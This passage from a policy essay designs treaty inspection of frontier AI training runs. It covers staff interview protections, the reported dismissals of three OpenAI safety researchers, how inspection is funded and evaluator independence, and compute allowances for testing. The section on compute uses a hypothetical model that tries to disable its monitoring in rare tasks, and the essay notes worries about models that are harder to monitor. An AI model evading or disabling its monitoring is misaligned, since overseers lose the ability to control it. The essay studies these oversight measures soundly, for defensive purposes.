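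Without access to Slack, assessors depend more on interviews and have less to check them against. Staff wrote their earlier messages before anyone could coach them on the interview questions, so assessors could compare those messages with the interview answers. Messages also contain a lot of gossip and personal information, which is a good reason to limit a search to the channels where a team discusses a covered run.

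In reply to the criticism, OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list. It also said it has a process for providing statements about things that assessors learn informally. Both are concessions, but each requires the assessor to go to the company first. Apollo Research had argued for more, writing in a post of 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later it accepted the narrower terms as a first step.

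Anthropic takes a more open approach by encouraging its staff to talk to METR. CNA reports that, the day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR had proposed that all developers allow private staff interviews. Encouragement makes candid talk more likely, and an employee could cite it if a manager later complained. But it is weaker than a right because the company can withdraw it, and Anthropic's public account of the arrangement does not appear to include any protection for staff who say something damaging.

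| Arrangement | Who selects | Host in the room | Refusal | Use of the answers | Protection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | No interview right | – | – | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors | Yes | State may object to questions | To establish relevant facts | None in the interview clause |
| Resolution 1441 | Inspectors | Only if inspectors allow it | Most people declined in practice | Any part of the inspectors' mandate | Interviews abroad, with family |
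| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | No published rule | No published rule | Publication needs attestation or independent proof | No published rule |
| METR at Anthropic | No approved list reported | No published rule | No published rule | METR publishes, subject to narrow redactions | No published rule |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The empty cells on protection became important in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, whom press reports identified as the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in work that partly involved an outside AI evaluation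 organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with that organisation.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

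Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies sharing any. In an open letter of 8 October, the three say that they acted within the working norms of the time and that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers also deny in the letter being the source of a press leak about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor, and that Wang says she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

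OpenAI answered on 9 October that there had been a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not describe the breach. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside auditors.

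Outsiders can't tell which side is right. thezvi leans towards the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, but accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. Other employees can't tell either, which is a problem for a right to interview them. Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was that they could be dismissed without explanation for working closely with outside safety groups. An engineer who half believes this will say very little to an inspector, even if the company had excellent grounds for all three dismissals.

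Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes how OpenAI reportedly dismissed two safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks. It also cites a Washington Post report that staff had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who reviewed Altman's conduct after the board tried to remove him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company.

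### What a protection clause must cover

Existing law would leave large gaps in protection for staff who talk to inspectors. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or specified people inside the company. That list doesn't include foreign inspectors or private evaluators such as METR. The rules for American nuclear plants are a better model. During an inspection, any worker may privately tell a federal inspector about a suspected violation, and the operator may not punish workers for giving the regulator information.

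The OpenAI dispute suggests that the agreement should define in advance what staff may tell inspectors, so that a conversation within those limits can't count as mishandling information. The three researchers asked OpenAI for something similar, a clear account of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". The agreement should also protect staff whose job is to deal with inspectors, as well as lone whistleblowers. Korbak's case concerned authorised daily contact, which gives an employer far more conversations to find fault with.

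If the company dismisses or demotes someone within, say, a year of their contact with inspectors, it should have to give written reasons with dates to an independent adjudicator. The adjudicator could read confidential company evidence that the public can't see, and decide whether the company would have done the same without the contact. The company should carry the burden of proof, because it holds nearly all the records. It could still dismiss an employee for selling training code to a competitor.

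Developers will object that this makes anyone who has met an inspector hard to dismiss, and that an underperforming employee might seek a meeting for that reason. Selecting interviewees at random reduces the problem, since most won't have volunteered. The adjudicator would also need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, or a company could have to spend months employing someone it reasonably distrusts.

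The right to interview staff should continue after their employment ends, because otherwise a host could remove a witness by dismissing them. The host would have to release former staff from secrecy agreements for interviews, and couldn't make their pay or equity depend on not talking to the inspectorate.

### An engineer who isn't on the list

Suppose that on day 136 the host of the reference run is still withholding its log for days 120 to 130. An engineer on the post-training team knows that one of the jobs labelled "customer service" was reinforcement learning, and she asks to speak privately with a resident inspector. The host has approved eight people for interviews, but she isn't one of them.

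Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could ask by name for an employee who wanted to speak to them, but a host official would sit beside her, and she would probably say nothing useful. Apollo's terms would require the inspector to tell the host before continuing the conversation. The host might approve the interview, but it would already know who had come forward. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 would give her a private interview and even a way out of the country. Under METR's published access terms at Anthropic, the conversation could apparently start at once, but she would depend on the company's goodwill afterwards.

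A workable treaty clause would let inspectors listen to anyone who approaches them, without telling the host, as long as the conversation covers only whether, when and where a breach took place. If the inspectors need more time with that person, they can add him or her to the next group of randomly chosen interviewees, so that the person's name appears as one of 12.

Inspectors also have to use what an employee tells them without exposing her. Suppose a log lists 400 jobs, 20 of them falsely labelled, and the host agrees to let inspectors open some of them in full. The host initially thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has talked. If the inspectors open only the job she named and find a false label, the host's estimate should rise to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%, because a single random pick would find a false label just 5% of the time. If they open that job and 19 others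 chosen at random, the estimate should rise only to about 15%, because 20 random picks would find at least one false label about 65% of the time.

The inspectors then have a finding based on the log, so they need neither the staff member's name nor the host's attestation. If she was mistaken, or the host sent her to waste their time, they have lost one of their 20 picks.

Suppose the host still dismisses her on day 140. She can ask the adjudicator to review the decision, and the inspectorate can confirm, with her consent, that she had spoken to it. The host may reply that it didn't know she had. The secrecy that protected her until then makes this reply easier to believe, so the adjudicator would have to look at whether the stated reason for the dismissal is credible and whether the host treated other engineers the same way.

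## Who pays for inspection

Somebody has to pay the adjudicator who reviews a dismissal, the inspectors who spend months at the cluster and the staff who escort them. If the agreement doesn't assign these costs, the inspectorate may have rights that it can't afford to use. If the host pays for everything, the inspectors depend financially on the party they have to check.

The AI industry has not yet agreed on who pays for inspection. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, it said there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable business model and asks who is paying for their work.

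### Separating the costs

The inspectors' pay and travel are the most visible cost. The developer's costs are mostly staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that engineers and security staff have to supervise evaluators, and that lawyers may have to check documents for personal data before the developer can share them. Standard contracts and a single liaison officer would reduce this work. Letting evaluators test checkpoints is fairly cheap, because the developer can use the same kind of interface it uses for finished models.

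Both sides need equipment, such as laptops, electricity meters and a secure room. The inspectors' own tests need computing time on advanced chips. An inspection can also delay the training run or cause damage. Charnock and colleagues warn that attacking a live monitoring system to test it could set off false alarms or disrupt real work.

An evaluator that takes no fee may still rely on the host for most of what it needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing, supplies devices and infrastructure, and lends the team workspace.

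### The nuclear rule on expenses

Paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153, the older model agreement, sets different terms for IAEA members and non-members. A member state and the IAEA each pay for carrying out their own responsibilities. The IAEA pays for its inspectors and their flights, while the state or the plant pays for escorts and record-keeping. The IAEA also pays for any additional measuring or sampling its inspectors request. If a specific request from the IAEA causes the state or a company extraordinary expenses, the IAEA reimburses them only if it agreed in advance to do so. A non-member state must reimburse all the IAEA's safeguards expenses under its agreement, but it can recover extraordinary expenses on the same condition.

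The Model Additional Protocol has no cost clause, but it operates as one agreement with the safeguards agreement, so the latter's cost clause, paragraph 15, also covers complementary access. If inspectors ask to see an undeclared building, the state pays for the escort and the IAEA pays to analyse the swabs. Advance agreement on extraordinary expenses is hard to reach at 24 hours' notice, because a site manager preparing for the visit is unlikely to settle costs with the IAEA in the same period.

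The U.S. government pays some of the inspection costs for American sites. Under *§ 784.4*, a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a site doesn't have to reimburse the government for the team that helps it prepare. The rule has no provision for the site's own staff time or lost production, so the owner presumably bears those costs.

Negotiators could adopt most of paragraph 15 in an AI agreement, but they would have to define "extraordinary". If inspectors asked the host of the reference run to pause a job for six hours, the pause would cost $240,000, at $2 an hour for each of the 20,000 chips (an assumed price used throughout this section). The host would call that cost extraordinary, but the inspectorate might call it a normal part of an inspection. They could avoid the argument by agreeing on a price list before the run starts.

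### Five sources of money

| Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All member states, by assessed shares | IAEA | Large contributors can pay late or block growth |
| The inspected state | Verification of declared chemical weapons | The inspectorate runs short if that state pays late |
| Licence holders, through fees | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Needs a regulator with legal powers |
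| The developer, directly | Accenture at Anthropic | The inspected company can stop paying |
| The evaluator, from its own funds | METR | Donations may be too small or stop |

The IAEA's member states pay assessed contributions, set by a common scale, and the United States covers about a quarter. In the early 2020s, the agency's regular budget for verification was roughly €150 million a year, or around €50,000 for each of about 3,000 annual verification activities, including the supporting laboratories, cameras and analysts. Governments can cut off this money, but the inspected plants cannot. For much of the period from the mid-1980s to 2003, governments allowed the IAEA's regular budget no real growth, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose a great deal.

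Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that declares chemical weapons pays for the verification of their storage and destruction as well as for destroying them, unless the convention's Executive Council decides otherwise. Members share the cost of inspecting ordinary chemical plants. Charging the states that declare weapons is fair to those that never had them, but late reimbursements contributed to a financial crisis at the inspectorate in the early 2000s. The convention also has a useful rule that if a state abuses its right to request a challenge inspection, the Council considers whether that state should bear some of the cost.

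US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Licence holders pay an annual fee of several million dollars for each operating power reactor, and the commission also bills them by the hour for inspections, including the time of resident inspectors. The commission hires the inspectors, and a plant can't lower its fees by asking for a more lenient one.

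Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is much closer to an ordinary consulting contract. Anthropic funds the work directly, citing its urgency, but says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, according to The Straits Times. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this idea to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. The partnership isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

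Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, the same order of magnitude as the IAEA's worldwide verification budget. The published figures don't show how much of the money will pay for evaluators inside Anthropic, and spending on "capacity" could include tools and training that Accenture later sells to others.

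METR raises its own money. The Straits Times reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and that its September talks with Anthropic were held on the assumption that METR would use its own funds. METR also assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Donors give METR more freedom than a client would, but a treaty inspectorate couldn't rely on them because it has to be able to promise that inspectors will still be there on day 150.

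### Should a developer pay its own inspector?

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September that called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times lists its minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. The letter's conditions, as reported, don't rule out a fixed fee from the developer. A stricter argument would:

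1. Whoever pays an inspector can end the contract.
2. An inspector who needs the contract renewed will soften findings.
3. Softened findings defeat the purpose of inspection.

A developer should therefore not pay its own inspector.

In most contracts, paying an inspector gives the host power over it, but a host that pays nothing can have the same power in a voluntary scheme because it can withdraw access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received only four, and refusing the company's money would not have gained it more time. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often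 necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

The second premise is too strong if it means that every inspector will soften findings. An evaluator known for soft reports may lose its reputation and then its work, and many professionals report bad news to the people who pay them. But good experimental evidence shows that the incentive matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and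 had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. The checks may have mattered more than the central fund. The checks would also be harder to copy in AI, at least for judgements about a model's behaviour, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A count of chip-hours can be checked more like a pollution reading, because a second inspector can repeat it from the same logs.

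Whether the third premise holds depends on what the inspection is for. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such a contractor can be very useful even with a mild public report, as long as it reports faults frankly in private. Under a treaty, though, the other states rely on the findings and can't repeat the work, so a softened finding defeats the purpose.

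A developer should not pay for inspections under a treaty, or for any evaluation that the public is supposed to trust, if paying means choosing the inspector and controlling the money. The developer's money can still fund the inspection under some arrangements where the developer can't decide whether to stop or renew the payments, because its influence comes mostly from that power.

An inspector's other business with the developer can give it a stronger interest in a favourable finding than the inspection fee does. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025 to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. NPR reports that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release on the evaluation. Accenture could lose sales as well as its evaluation contract if its findings were unfavourable. In a well-known precedent from accounting, Arthur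 Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

The prospect of being bought can raise the same problem. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the company down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator hoping to accept such an offer would have far more at stake than a fee. Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Critics including David Sacks,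 a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

### Keeping the money and removing the influence

A levy paid through a third party lets developers fund inspection without choosing the inspectors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But the companies would still share an interest in cheap and lenient inspections, and an industry body is poorly placed to guard against that. A fund with independent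 trustees and a compulsory levy would be better.

Fixed terms also reduce the payer's influence. The host could pay the full cost of inspecting a run into an escrow account before day 1 and be unable to withdraw it until the inspectorate has delivered its report. A team barred from inspecting the developer's next run would have little reason to hope for renewal. A longer term that can't be extended, such as three years, would have much the same effect and preserve more of the team's knowledge of the company.

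A regulator or treaty body could also assign the inspectors, preferably at random from an approved list. Random assignment needs a long list, but NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Assigning individuals rather than whole organisations would help with both problems, since a mixed team can leave out anyone with a close tie to the host.

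Government funding takes control of the inspectors away from the developer but may give it to the government. A host state that wants its national champion to win could underfund the inspectors or pay them late. The United States and China would both be tempted to do this under a treaty between them. The host should therefore pay the inspectorate before training begins, and a missed payment should delay the start of the run, so that the host has a reason to pay on time.

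### What inspecting the reference run would cost

Suppose six resident inspectors stay for all 150 training days, or 30 person-months. At 40 hours a week each, they work about 5,140 hours in total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recently charged a little over $300 an hour for its professional staff, a rate that covers support and overheads as well as salaries. At $320 an hour, the six inspectors cost about $1.65 million, or $55,000 per person-month. The other unit costs in the table are invented.

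| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' time | 30 person-months at $320 an hour | $1.65 million |
| Travel and housing | $10,000 per person-month | $0.30 million |
| Equipment | Lump sum | $0.20 million |
| Host's escorts, lawyers and engineers | 15 person-months at $40,000 | $0.60 million |
| Computing for inspectors' tests | 1% of the run | $1.44 million |
| Delay | One idle day for the whole cluster | $0.96 million |
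| Total | | $5.15 million |

The run uses 72 million chip-hours (20,000 chips × 24 hours × 150 days), which cost $144 million at $2 each. Inspection, at $5.15 million, adds about 3.6%. Its share of the developer's total cost would be smaller, because the developer also pays for researchers, data and failed experiments. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For a run of that size, $5.15 million would add about 0.5%, though a larger run would probably need more inspection.

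AI researchers can earn much more than nuclear inspectors. If the hourly rate tripled, the total would rise to about $8.4 million, or 5.9% of the chip cost. Ten idle days would cost even more, at $9.6 million. That is nearly six times the cost of inspectors in the table, and it excludes any sales lost by releasing the model late. A developer may therefore have a better case for objecting to the cost of delay than to the cost of inspectors' salaries.

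The agreement should assign the cost of a delay according to what caused it. The inspectorate would pay for a pause that it ordered outside the agreed rules, and the host would pay for one caused by missing records or a locked door. Pauses within an agreed allowance, perhaps 24 hours over the whole run, would be an ordinary cost to the host. Without such a limit, a hostile state could use inspections to slow a rival's work. A host could also blame inspectors for delays they didn't cause, so claims should be based on the job logs.

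The inspectorate's share of the budget, including computing, is about $3.6 million, which a levy of five cents per chip-hour would cover. Inspecting twelve such runs a year would cost it about $43 million and take 360 person-months, or 30 people working all year. Developers could easily afford this, but it may be harder to find 30 people who understand frontier training, can pass a security check and have no close ties to the host.

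### Why computing time needs its own clause

An inspectorate with plenty of money may still be unable to test a model. The host won't normally let the weights leave its servers, so inspectors can't rent chips elsewhere and run the model there. They need time on the host's machines, and if the host decides how much time they get, it can limit what they find out.

Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring once in every 10,000 long tasks. Inspectors who run 30,000 tasks have about a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 26%. If each task uses eight chips for three hours, the larger test takes 720,000 chip-hours, which is the 1% in the budget, and the smaller one takes 72,000. A host could grant full access to the model, staff and documents and still leave inspectors likely to miss the behavior by providing only 72,000 chip-hours.

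Inspectors could also use computing power to check a cap on training, by repeating the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and seeing whether the result roughly matches the host's records. If all 20,000 chips had worked for ten hours between the checkpoints, this would take about 200,000 chip-hours. Inspectors with a small computing allowance would have to accept the host's log for most of the run.

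The 2026 contracts leave much of this to the company. OpenAI promises Apollo Research and Transluce the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", but the terms quoted by thezvi don't give an amount. METR's work is subject to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", which Mother Jones criticises as undefined. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. That is a good safeguard for readers, but it doesn't replace the tests that Transluce couldn't run. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation could not query the model involved.

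A treaty should state the allowance in chip-hours, because a sum of money buys less when chips become scarce and the host sets the price. For the reference run, the host could provide 720,000 chip-hours without charge. The inspectorate could buy more at a price fixed before the run, much as the IAEA pays for extra sampling, up to a ceiling that protects the host's schedule. The clause should also guarantee when the chips will be available, since an allowance that the host can postpone until day 181 is of little use for finding a breach on day 120. Inspectors should choose their own tests and be able to keep the details from the staff who train the model, since the staff might otherwise prepare the model for those tests. The inspectors' chip-hours should not count towards the host's cap, but the logs should record them separately so that the host can't label some of its own training as inspection.
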